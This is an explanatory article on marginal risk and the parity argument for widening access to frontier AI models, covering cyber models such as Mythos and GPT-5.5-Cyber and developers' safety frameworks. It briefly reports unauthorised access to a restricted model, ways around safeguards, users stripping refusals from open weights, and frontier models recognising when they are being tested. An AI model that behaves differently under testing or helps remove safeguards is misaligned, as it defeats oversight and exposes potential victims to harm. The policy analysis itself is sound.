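# Competitor parity and marginal risk as reasons to widen access to frontier AI models

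## Marginal risk, baselines and decisions to widen access

When an AI model is good at breaking into computers, or at the biology needed to make a weapon, its developer may limit it to a few chosen partners, or offer it to the public with filters that block dangerous requests. When developers reconsider these restrictions, one argument for relaxing them is that a rival's model, or one that anybody can download, can already do the same things, so widening access to this one adds little risk. Researchers call this added risk *marginal risk*. Companies, researchers and officials disagree about whether to base access decisions on it, and about whether anyone can measure it.

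Suppose a developer has a model that finds and exploits flaws in widely used software. Only fifty organisations that the developer has vetted, mostly banks, utilities and software companies, can use it. Some weeks later a rival releases a model that seems about as good, and anyone with an account can use it. The developer then asks to open its own model to everyone. It argues that attackers can already get this kind of help from the rival, so the vetting protects nobody and only keeps honest customers away.

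Much of this happened in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave about 40 companies a model called Mythos so that defenders could repair flaws before attackers found them. A week later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offered its own GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users, according to AFP's *OpenAI announces restricted-access cybersecurity model*. By the end of the month Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 organisations, for a total of about 120, and the White House objected. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, officials cited security and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work. Unlike in the invented case, neither company had opened its least restricted cyber model to the public, and the reported dispute over the 70 organisations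 was not about what rivals offered.

### Absolute and marginal risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. *Absolute risk* is the total risk, with no comparison case. For example, US aviation guidance limits the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, regardless of how safe other aircraft are.

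*Marginal risk* is a difference between two states of the world:

marginal risk = R(with the expansion) − R(baseline)

Here R is the expected harm in a whole world, including all its models, attackers and defenders. It is the sum of *p* × *s* over all possible harmful events, where *p* is the probability of each event over a year and *s* is its severity. Because R covers the whole world, an attacker who switches models and does the same damage doesn't change R, even though the second developer now has an attacker among its users. The difference in R between the worlds with and without the expansion can also be negative, meaning that wider access reduces expected harm, if it lets enough defenders patch their systems in time.

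A limit can also be set on marginal risk. Koessler and her co-authors give the example of a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. A rise from 2 to 3 per cent is one percentage point but a 50 per cent relative increase, so a marginal figure means little without its units.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, gives a practical reason for working with differences in risk rather than absolute levels. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability, but people can sometimes compare two situations meaningfully even when both probabilities are uncertain.

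Sources measure marginal risk against different baselines. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define it as the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also counted other AI models among the existing technologies in its 2024 report on open model weights. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) instead defines marginal risk as the risk that the use of language models adds, compared with nobody using them at all. It estimates that baseline from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement. It notes that this works differently for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, since those scenarios cannot occur without AI.

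*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) separates inherent risk, the level before any protective measures, from residual risk, the level that remains after them. This distinction, which comes from ordinary risk management, matters for decisions about access because removing a filter changes a model's residual risk but not its capabilities or inherent risk. Both terms of the formula should therefore use residual risk.

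### The choice of baseline

Williams and colleagues list four baselines in use or under discussion for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day:

- Human performance: how the model does on specific tasks beside people who attempt the same tasks.
- The world of an earlier year, for instance one with only the models of 2023.
- The developer's own previous model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made this comparison when it examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.
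- A competitor's model.

Comparing a model with human performance yields scores on tasks. To estimate R from those scores, someone still has to estimate how much a better score would increase the number or severity of attacks. Comparing a model with the developer's previous one doesn't show how much risk the previous model added when it was released.

The question of competitors depends mostly on a coarser distinction, which Alaga and Chen (2025) draw in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A *pre-AI baseline* is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so unlike the pre-AI baseline, it changes whenever somebody releases a more dangerous model. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found the developers inconsistent in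 specifying which baseline they meant.

Experiments also have a baseline, even when the experimenters do not name one. In a human-uplift study, people attempt a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without the model's help. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that such studies in biology and cybersecurity typically compare the model's output with internet search results. The paper also records a suggestion that other available language models might be a more useful baseline than the web for assessing the marginal risk of a particular release. That comparison would show what the model adds beyond its rivals, rather than beyond a search engine.

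An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that serious cyberattacks on hospitals are the only harm, that all are equally severe, and that everyone agrees on the following estimates.

| State of the world | Expected attacks per year |
|---|---|
| Only the tools of 2023 | 10 |
| Today: the rival's model open to everyone, the developer's own behind vetting | 30 |
| After the expansion: both models open to everyone | 31 |

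The same release has a marginal risk of 31 − 10 = 21 attacks a year against the pre-AI baseline and 31 − 30 = 1 against the post-AI baseline. The difference is the 20 attacks a year that the rival's model and everything else since 2023 had already brought about before the release.

The order of releases also matters under a post-AI baseline. Suppose there were 14 attacks a year before either company opened its model, and that the first release would raise the number to 30 and the second to 31, whichever company went first. The first company would then have a marginal risk of 16 and the second a marginal risk of 1, though their models are equally dangerous. Absolute risk after both releases is 31 whichever baseline is used. A regulator who tolerated no more than 25 attacks a year would find the world over the limit both before and after the second release.

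Critics of the post-AI baseline worry about what happens to total risk when the baseline rises with each release. *The case against counting rivals' models in the baseline* discusses this concern.

### Steps in widening access

An *expansion decision* gives more users access to a model, loosens its safeguards or releases its weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Developers often widen access in stages, usually starting with a handful of selected partners. Anthropic began this way with Mythos. OpenAI did the same in November 2026 with GPT-6 Cyber, which only a small number of approved customers could use at first (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

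The next, larger group consists of users who pass a check. By OpenAI's own count, its Trusted Access for Cyber programme already covered thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams in April 2026. Later that month OpenAI opened the programme to every level of American government, including state and local offices, subject to verification. Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, contrasts this with Anthropic's tighter control over Mythos. Partners and vetted users differ partly in how they are selected, since the developer picks each partner organisation but sets criteria for vetted users that any applicant may meet.

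The next stage is general access, when anyone with an account can use the model, though not necessarily all of its capabilities. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, was a version of the restricted Mythos 5 with added barriers against malicious use (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*). OpenAI similarly planned to release GPT-6 Astra broadly but reserve its full cyber capability for a limited group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*).

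Loosening safeguards is a separate choice, and a developer can make it for a few users or for all of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* shows how much this choice changed what the model would do under OpenAI's arrangement of May 2026. The public version of GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit for a known flaw. The version for vetted defenders wrote the exploit and documented it. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is meant for authorised testing of critical systems, also ran the attack against a test server and took it over. OpenAI stressed that the Cyber variant was no smarter than the standard model and only refused less. Readers therefore learn little from hearing that a developer has "released" a model unless they also know which version it released, with which safeguards, and to whom.

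A developer can reverse each of these steps as long as it runs the model on its own computers. Anthropic had to do so within days of releasing Fable 5, when the US Department of Commerce ordered it on 12 June 2026 to cut off access over export-control concerns. The model returned on 1 July (dates from The News International's *Fable 5 returns*, 2026) with a new classifier that blocks sensitive requests before they reach the model. Anthropic warned that the classifier may also stop some legitimate coding work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. A developer can therefore withdraw a hosted model or change its safeguards for all users at once, but it cannot take back help that the model has already given. For example, an attack program that somebody obtained in the first week keeps working until the owners of the target fix the flaw.

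A restricted release does not always stay restricted. Bloomberg reporters Lowenkron and Anderson (2026) write in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* that a small group in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. A developer who discovers such a breach can at least close the accounts involved.

No one can reverse the release of a model's weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately and alter it, and Bengio and colleagues point out that users can remove its safeguards far more easily than those of a hosted model. Websites that distribute models can delete their copies, which hinders casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere or keep one on a disk. Fixes reach only users who install them. Developers who widen access this way therefore also give up much of their control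 over safeguards.

### The parity argument

A *parity claim* holds that another available model has comparable dangerous capability and equal or weaker safeguards. Anthropic made a narrow one during the Fable 5 dispute. As Anthropic understood it, the government had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration, found that it exposed a few minor flaws already known to specialists, and replied that "other publicly available models are able to discover them as well", with no need for a bypass. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* quotes the statement. Anthropic was defending access that it had already given, and it was speaking of a few particular flaws, not of everything Fable 5 could do. A developer who wants to widen access needs a broader claim and several further premises:

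1. The other model is about as capable as the developer's own at the dangerous tasks in question.
2. The other model's safeguards are no stronger than those the developer's model would have after the expansion.
3. The people who would misuse the developer's model have real access to the other one: they know of it, can afford it, can operate it and can pass whatever checks stand in the way.
4. These people substitute. When the developer refuses them, they go to the other model and get the same help there.
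5. Harm does not grow with the number of suppliers or users. Two open models do no more damage than one, and nobody gains by combining them.
6. Therefore the expansion adds little risk.

One premise can have support while another fails, as in May 2026. There was some evidence for premise 1. The Decoder reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GPT-5.5 completed every step in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos in 3 of 10. A source had also told the news site Axios that GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly on par with Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws. Premise 3 failed for attackers who could pass neither company's checks. They had no authorised way to use either model, because OpenAI reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted defenders of critical infrastructure and Anthropic limited Mythos to its own partners. A developer could have met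 premise 3 by citing the public version of GPT-5.5 instead, since that was easy to access. But that version refused to write the exploit, so premise 2 would have depended on how strict the developer itself meant to remain.

The argument also fits some harms better than others. Premises 3 and 4 are about people who seek out dangerous help. A person who receives bad medical advice from a chatbot was not looking for harm and would not have gone to a rival to find it, so for accidents like this the argument depends almost entirely on premise 5.

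*How well parity between models can be established* tests premises 1 and 2, and *Whether one more supplier adds to the harm* tests premises 3, 4 and 5. All five premises concern a single decision by a single developer. *Whether the criterion lowers safety standards over time* covers what happens when many developers reason this way one after another.

Line 6 is a claim about an amount of risk, measured from a post-AI baseline. To conclude that an expansion is permissible, a developer also needs the premise that an expansion is acceptable if it adds little risk on this measure. In the hospital example, someone could grant every premise, agree that the expansion adds one attack a year, and still object that 31 a year is too many. *The case that availability elsewhere justifies wider access* gives the reasons for accepting the extra premise. *The case for lowering safeguards only under stated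 conditions* attaches requirements to it, some of which developers have written into their own safety frameworks. Those who would keep rivals' models out of the baseline reject the premise.

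## The case that availability elsewhere justifies wider access

Supporters of the parity argument hold that a developer may widen access when doing so adds little to what people can already do with other tools. Most of the reasons for this view come from an earlier dispute over whether companies should let anyone download their models' weights.

### The dispute over open models

In March 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a language model, to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence. Copies soon leaked, and two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive with their concerns. In the same year researchers warned that downloadable models could help people make bioweapons, break into computers and run scams. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) replied that most such warnings did not show what open models added to existing dangers.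 One of its examples is that an open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the public internet. Researchers who don't state what they are comparing the model with can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. The paper's 25 authors include academics and employees of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla.AI, companies that release or host open models.

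The authors propose six steps for analysing any kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how somebody would carry it out, and who that would be. A lone hacker has different methods and resources from a state.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences without open models, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk. A model that repeats what Wikipedia contains merely duplicates an existing risk, whereas one that users can train to produce sexual images of a particular person creates a new one.
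5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, including with new defences that AI makes possible.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will adapt.

In steps 2 and 3, the baseline is today's world without open models. It falls between a pre-AI baseline, which would also exclude closed models, and a post-AI baseline, which would include open ones. Step 4 also allows other comparisons, such as releasing a model's weights versus offering the same model through a hosted service. The authors warn against assuming that the hosted version is safe, because users can sometimes trick it or retrain it into giving dangerous help. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) reports that an earlier policy brief by some of the same authors had already suggested closed models and pre-existing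 technologies as the two reference points.

Kapoor and colleagues mainly ask how much risk open models add as a class. A developer who points to a rival's open model is asking a narrower question, which is how much risk one more model adds once others have been released. That added risk can be close to zero even when the risk from the whole class is large.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven studies, one for each kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. The exception was a 2023 study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material by Thiel and colleagues. In the others the missing parts were often the ones that a marginal estimate needs most:

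- On bioweapons, Gopal and colleagues described the threat clearly but did not compare the model's help with information on the internet, or explain how a lone attacker would proceed without a model.
- On cyberattacks, Seger and colleagues gave no evidence that open models had contributed to any incident by helping to create malware.
- On disinformation, Musser showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write. He did not estimate the cost of spreading it through fake accounts, which is probably the larger expense.
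- On personalised scam emails, Hazell did not examine whether the emails would get past the filters in email services and operating systems.

The paper adds that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but does not by itself demonstrate an added risk. Anyone arguing for wider access on grounds of parity needs evidence that a release adds little risk, which is stronger than a lack of evidence that it adds any. For biology, the paper cites two studies from early 2024, which found that language models were not significantly better than internet access for finding the information an attack requires. Those studies tested the models of that time.

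They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing and breaking into systems, and fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails. They also knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated this work with open models. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop and face-swapping software had long existed, and a single Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 such images, but people with little skill could now use an open model that someone had tuned to depict a specific person.

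The conclusion about software flaws is now out of date. It rested on the paper's stated assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. Two years later, Anthropic judged Mythos so good at finding flaws that it initially limited access to about 40 companies. The method has held up better, though the paper never presented it as a complete rule for releases. It has no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it covers only risks that somebody has already thought of.

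The US government took up the marginal approach in July 2024. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had asked the Department of Commerce for a report on open weights, which the department's NTIA wrote. The report's section *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares three options: restrict the weights of powerful models, monitor these models and prepare to respond, or accept and promote openness. The agency chose monitoring and advised against restricting the wide availability of weights at that time.

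This answer was provisional. The NTIA wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence and, if necessary, act on it, including by restricting access to models. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, part of the evaluation was to measure how long a capability takes to pass from leading proprietary models to open ones. Officials can use that lag to estimate roughly how long they have between first seeing a dangerous capability and its appearance in a publicly downloadable model. (*How well parity between models can be established* reports measurements of it.) President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. By then, companies were starting to include the comparison with existing tools in their own safety rules.

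### Why little added risk might be enough

The simplest argument compares what a safeguard costs with what it prevents. Vetting and refusals inconvenience honest users whether or not they stop any attacker. Let *H* be the harm that people would do each year with the model's help if the safeguard were gone, and let *s* be the share of that harm that they do anyway, because they switch to another model. Then

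benefit of the safeguard = (1 − *s*) × *H*

As *s* approaches 1, vetting prevents almost no attacks but still burdens honest users. In the hospital example, suppose attackers would use the developer's model in 20 attacks a year if it were open to everyone, and would carry out 19 of those with the rival's model if vetting shut them out. Then *s* is 0.95 and vetting prevents one attack a year, the difference between the 31 attacks after the expansion and the 30 before it.

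Kapoor and colleagues come close to this argument when they discuss intimate imagery. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so people will keep misusing the ones already released even if future models have robust safeguards. The researchers still think it feasible and right to crack down on the distribution of such images and of models tailored to make them. They also call the marginal risk of open models considerable because they compare them with older tools such as Photoshop. Someone who accepted all their facts but compared a new image model with those already on people's laptops could find a much smaller marginal risk.

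The formula also shows a limit to the argument, since a high *s* is decisive only when *H* is modest or substitution is very nearly complete. If the harm is as large as a pandemic, a safeguard that prevents a twentieth of the expected loss may be worth a great deal of inconvenience. *Whether one more supplier adds to the harm* examines the evidence on how often people switch.

A second argument is that if attackers can already use an equivalent model, withholding this one mainly slows defenders. Defenders have to find and fix every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Kapoor and colleagues point out that defenders know their own systems better than outsiders do and can use AI to analyse signals from them very quickly. Google, for instance, used language models in its malware-detection service VirusTotal to explain what a suspicious file does. Withholding models can also hinder researchers.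 In 2022 Park and colleagues needed a model without safety filters to simulate human behaviour online, including toxic speech.

Chinese proponents of open weights make a similar case in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI issued together. They write that defenders can inspect and adapt an open model and run it on their own machines. This speeds up their response to an attack and makes them less dependent on a few closed suppliers. Teams that test a system by attacking it can also use the same tools that real adversaries would. If these gains are large enough, the marginal risk is negative.

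But an argument for giving defenders access does not by itself justify giving everyone access. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* includes a middle course for models with strong dual-use cyber capabilities. Meta commits to studying how much such a capability helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, and to considering deployments that favour defenders, such as access for major software providers and widely used open-source projects. To justify general access, a developer would have to show that vetting excludes too many defenders, such as small hospitals and volunteers who maintain free software, or gives them access too late.

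Kapoor and colleagues judged the risk from flaw-finding to be low because they assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools. Giving everyone access to a model on the same day gives up that lead, but little is lost if a rival's model has already ended it. The argument from defence therefore depends on whether the claim of parity is true. According to Tse and colleagues, the net effect depends on whether defenders adapt faster than open models improve and threat actors obtain them.

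The third argument is that if risk assessment is meant to protect potential victims such as hospitals, it should consider how many attacks happen, regardless of which company's model the attackers use. A hospital whose patient records have been encrypted by an attacker is no better off because the attacker used one company's model rather than another's. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, takes a similar view of the scope of company safety rules. It considers such rules especially valuable where a model raises marginal risk and so is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

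Judging by effects is a stricter standard than it may seem. Keeping a model closed doesn't count in a developer's favor if its filters are easy to get around, which is why Kapoor and colleagues insist on testing them. The standard also requires developers to count indirect effects, including how other developers respond to their decisions. Comparing two models on release day misses these effects, which are discussed in *Whether the criterion lowers safety standards over time*.

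### The comparison inside company thresholds

Many developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, finds them in nine companies' policies, including those of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. If a company defines a threshold by comparison with tools that people already have, a model that only matches those tools doesn't reach it, so the policy requires no special safeguards for that model and the company has none to loosen.

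According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published biosafety thresholds mostly depend on whether a model could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or use biological threats, compared with other available resources.

Meta once used an especially demanding test of marginal risk. The thresholds in its *Frontier AI Framework*, first published in February 2025, depended on how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, meaning a described path to a catastrophe. On a natural reading, the second model to offer the same help could not meet this test, because the attacker could have used the first. For a model that did meet it, the measure was "Do not release" at high risk and "Stop" at critical risk.

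On 7 April 2026 Meta replaced that framework with version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The main standard is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Meta defines this as being a material factor in the outcome, whereas a model that uniquely enables an outcome is the essential controlling factor. A model can be a material factor in an attack even if the attacker could have used a rival company's model, so parity is a much weaker defence under the new wording. Meta also relaxed its rules for high-risk and critical-risk models. It may now deploy a high-risk model once it has shown that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, and it may keep developing a critical-risk model with mitigations. The old wording remains in one part of the critical threshold, which covers models whose deployment could uniquely enable a threat scenario when Meta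 cannot mitigate the risk.

Version 2 also contains two different baselines. To decide which catastrophes the framework covers, Meta asks whether an outcome is "net new", meaning that people could not cause it today with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. Competitors' models don't affect this baseline because it excludes such AI. But Meta's glossary describes uplift studies in which the control group may use existing AI models as well as textbooks and the internet. A catastrophe could therefore fall within the framework because nobody could cause it without AI, while an uplift study of Meta's newest model showed no effect because the control group used a competitor's model. Meta also uses other evidence, including tests against human experts, so it would not assess the risk from that result alone.

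Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at material uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools". If "existing tools" includes other companies' models, an Amazon model that is no more helpful than a freely downloadable one falls short of the threshold, however dangerous both may be. If the phrase means only search engines and reference works, a rival's model doesn't affect whether Amazon's meets the threshold.

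The February version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is less explicit. It tracks whether a model could give "significant capability uplift" to someone trying to develop and deploy such a weapon. Uplift means improvement over some baseline, but this definition doesn't specify one, so it leaves open whether Microsoft would count rivals' models.

### Open weights and the distance from the frontier

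Tse and colleagues apply the marginal approach to open-weight models near the frontier, whose release cannot be undone. They accept the core of the parity argument, that if an open model only replicates abilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere, "its net added risk is minimal". They say developers should compare a planned release with existing tools and proprietary models, but report that most current evaluations still do not do this systematically, much the same gap that Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024.

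However, they deny that a comparison at release settles how much harm will follow. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that works through problems step by step before answering. If users can get around such a model's refusals, its better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and later training by others can weaken its protections further. Frontier models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, so a reassuring result before release may not predict how a model behaves in use. They want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training data, training methods, tools or release method.

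Open weights also change what a developer should compare. A hosted model can be judged as its provider runs it, with filters and monitoring in place, but an open model should be judged by the most dangerous capability that a well-resourced team could draw out of it with further training. Such a team can remove the safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then run without any special skill. Two models that behave alike on release day may therefore differ greatly in what people can do with them a month later.

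Tse and colleagues then base the level of scrutiny on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. For a model at parity, developers should follow standardised evaluation protocols and shared safety guidance. For a model well below the frontier, simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry are enough.

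This scale is easy to apply, but a model's distance from the closed frontier is a poor measure of whether people can already get the same capabilities elsewhere. In April 2026 Mythos was among the most capable closed models at finding software flaws, and only Anthropic's chosen partners were authorised to use it. An open model of equal ability would have counted as a release at parity and received the middle level of scrutiny, although it would have given the public a capability that most people could not get elsewhere. Each advance by closed developers also moves older open models further from the frontier, and so towards lighter scrutiny, without making them less dangerous. The paper recognises part of this problem. It warns that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases even when each looks acceptable, and it asks developers to review periodically whether the threshold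 for release should change.

In this scheme, developers base the release decision on a model's remaining risk rather than on parity. They sort models into green, yellow and red zones, counting the risk from altered versions that others might make. They may publish the full weights of a green model. A yellow model calls for a staged or restricted release, and developers suspend the release of a model that crosses a red line, such as one for biological or cyber threats. Z.AI staged the release of its own GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested it under controlled conditions, then Z.AI widened access through a hosted service, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

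## The case for lowering safeguards only under stated conditions

Some developers accept the parity argument that a rival's conduct can lower a developer's obligations, but only if the developer passes tests it set in advance. Setting the tests early matters because a company is most tempted to relax its safeguards when they are driving customers away, and by then it has an interest in judging the evidence sufficient.

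In April 2025, OpenAI published conditions for lowering its safeguards. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also made some of their commitments depend on what rivals do. At Meta, Amazon and perhaps Microsoft, by contrast, other companies' models mainly affect whether the company's own model reaches a threshold.

### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model brings a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI promises to release a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and to have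 safeguards for a Critical model during development as well.

Rivals' models have little bearing on whether a model reaches these levels. In biology, for example, OpenAI asks whether the model gives people with basic training meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021, a pre-AI baseline. OpenAI considers rivals' models afterwards, when it decides how strong the safeguards must be. Its marginal risk clause applies when another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI says it included the clause because such a system could raise the risk in the world and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it. In the earlier formula, *s* has risen, so each safeguard prevents less.

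OpenAI may then lower its safeguards only in that capability area, subject to five conditions. A rival's unguarded cyber model, for example, would not justify weaker filters on biology.

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this, by establishing what the rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it. The framework's rules for testing OpenAI's own models suggest what rigour would require. Testers use a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They could do the same with a rival's open-weight model. With a hosted model, they would mostly see what gets past the rival's filters, and would need the rival's own reports or tests by a government institute for the rest. Some safeguards, such as monitoring users, are even harder to assess because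 outsiders cannot observe them, whereas anyone with an account can try to trick a filter.

Late in 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* reported that the company was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Its example was a pause in training and evaluation rather than a change to misuse filters, but the same lack of information would make it hard to confirm that a closed rival's safeguards were weaker.

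OpenAI must also assess that lowering its safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Overall risk is R in the formula for marginal risk, so OpenAI would need evidence on substitution and the effect of a second supplier as well as on capability. The framework gives no figure for a meaningful increase, so it is unclear whether the one extra attack a year in the hospital example would count. A high overall risk would not by itself fail this test, because the baseline includes the rival's model.

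The condition that outsiders can check most easily is that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment. To meet it, the company only has to announce that it is making one, without naming the rival, listing the safeguards it has relaxed or publishing its estimate of the overall risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that introduced the clause, suggests that the announcement would come before the change, but the clause does not specify when. The timing would matter most for a release of weights, which nobody can reverse.

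OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, a floor meant to avoid a race to the bottom. It could show this by having the same experts attack both models and measuring how long they need to obtain dangerous help from each. The comparison is harder when companies protect their models in different ways, such as when one has stricter filters and the other vets its customers more carefully. If the rival has published its weights and users have stripped out the refusals, almost any working filter would satisfy the condition. The floor therefore constrains OpenAI most when the rival is only slightly less careful. Two developers with the same rule could not take turns undercutting each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But a third company without the rule could draw both of them down to just above its own level.

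Outsiders also cannot easily measure how far OpenAI would be lowering its safeguards if they do not know how strong those safeguards had to be beforehand. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the standard for High safeguards as "super vague" and finds it unclear how much assurance would suffice.

Finally, OpenAI must share information to validate its claim that its safeguards remain more protective than its rival's. Results from independent testers who tried to break both companies' safeguards would be good evidence. OpenAI does not have to share the evidence that overall risk would stay about the same, although that claim is harder to establish and matters more to potential victims.

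OpenAI judges all five conditions itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. The advisory group may consult outside experts but does not have to.

Rivals' models can also affect the decision even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the model's capabilities, the threats, the safeguards and the baseline risk from other companies' models. The five conditions don't apply to its use of that baseline, so the group could accept weaker safeguards partly because of what rivals have released, without OpenAI announcing an adjustment. The framework's general disclosure rules would still require OpenAI to publish its reasons for the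 deployment, though it may redact them to protect safety or intellectual property.

### Criticism of the clause and the planned rewrite

The day after OpenAI published the clause, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Fortune). He objected that companies were racing to build uncontrollable AI despite admitting the risks. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Fortune that the clause showed that competitive pressure really governs the company's decisions.

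The floor partly answers the charge of a race to the bottom, since OpenAI would always have to keep stronger safeguards than the other company. It does not answer Tegmark's wider objection to building such systems at all. Marcus also took the clause as a sign that none of OpenAI's safety promises is "carved in stone". The five conditions cannot refute that, because OpenAI can rewrite them.

Under OpenAI's clause, a rival's release could reduce the safeguards that a Critical model needs, but OpenAI would still have to meet the conditions and keep some safeguards in place. This is narrower than Goldman and Kahn's description of OpenAI as willing to consider releasing a model of critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

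In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In a May document on compliance with Californian and European rules, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The update had not appeared by 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity, and linked to the 2025 version.

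Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework, still in preparation, that would require developers to make structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before continuing certain frontier training runs. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026, so the April 2025 clause was probably still in force then. It is unclear whether the clause will survive the rewrite.

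### Anthropic's change of approach

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, excluded other companies' models from the baseline, so a rival's release could not make a Claude model seem safer. The October 2024 version added an exception under which Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still committed the company to measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels".

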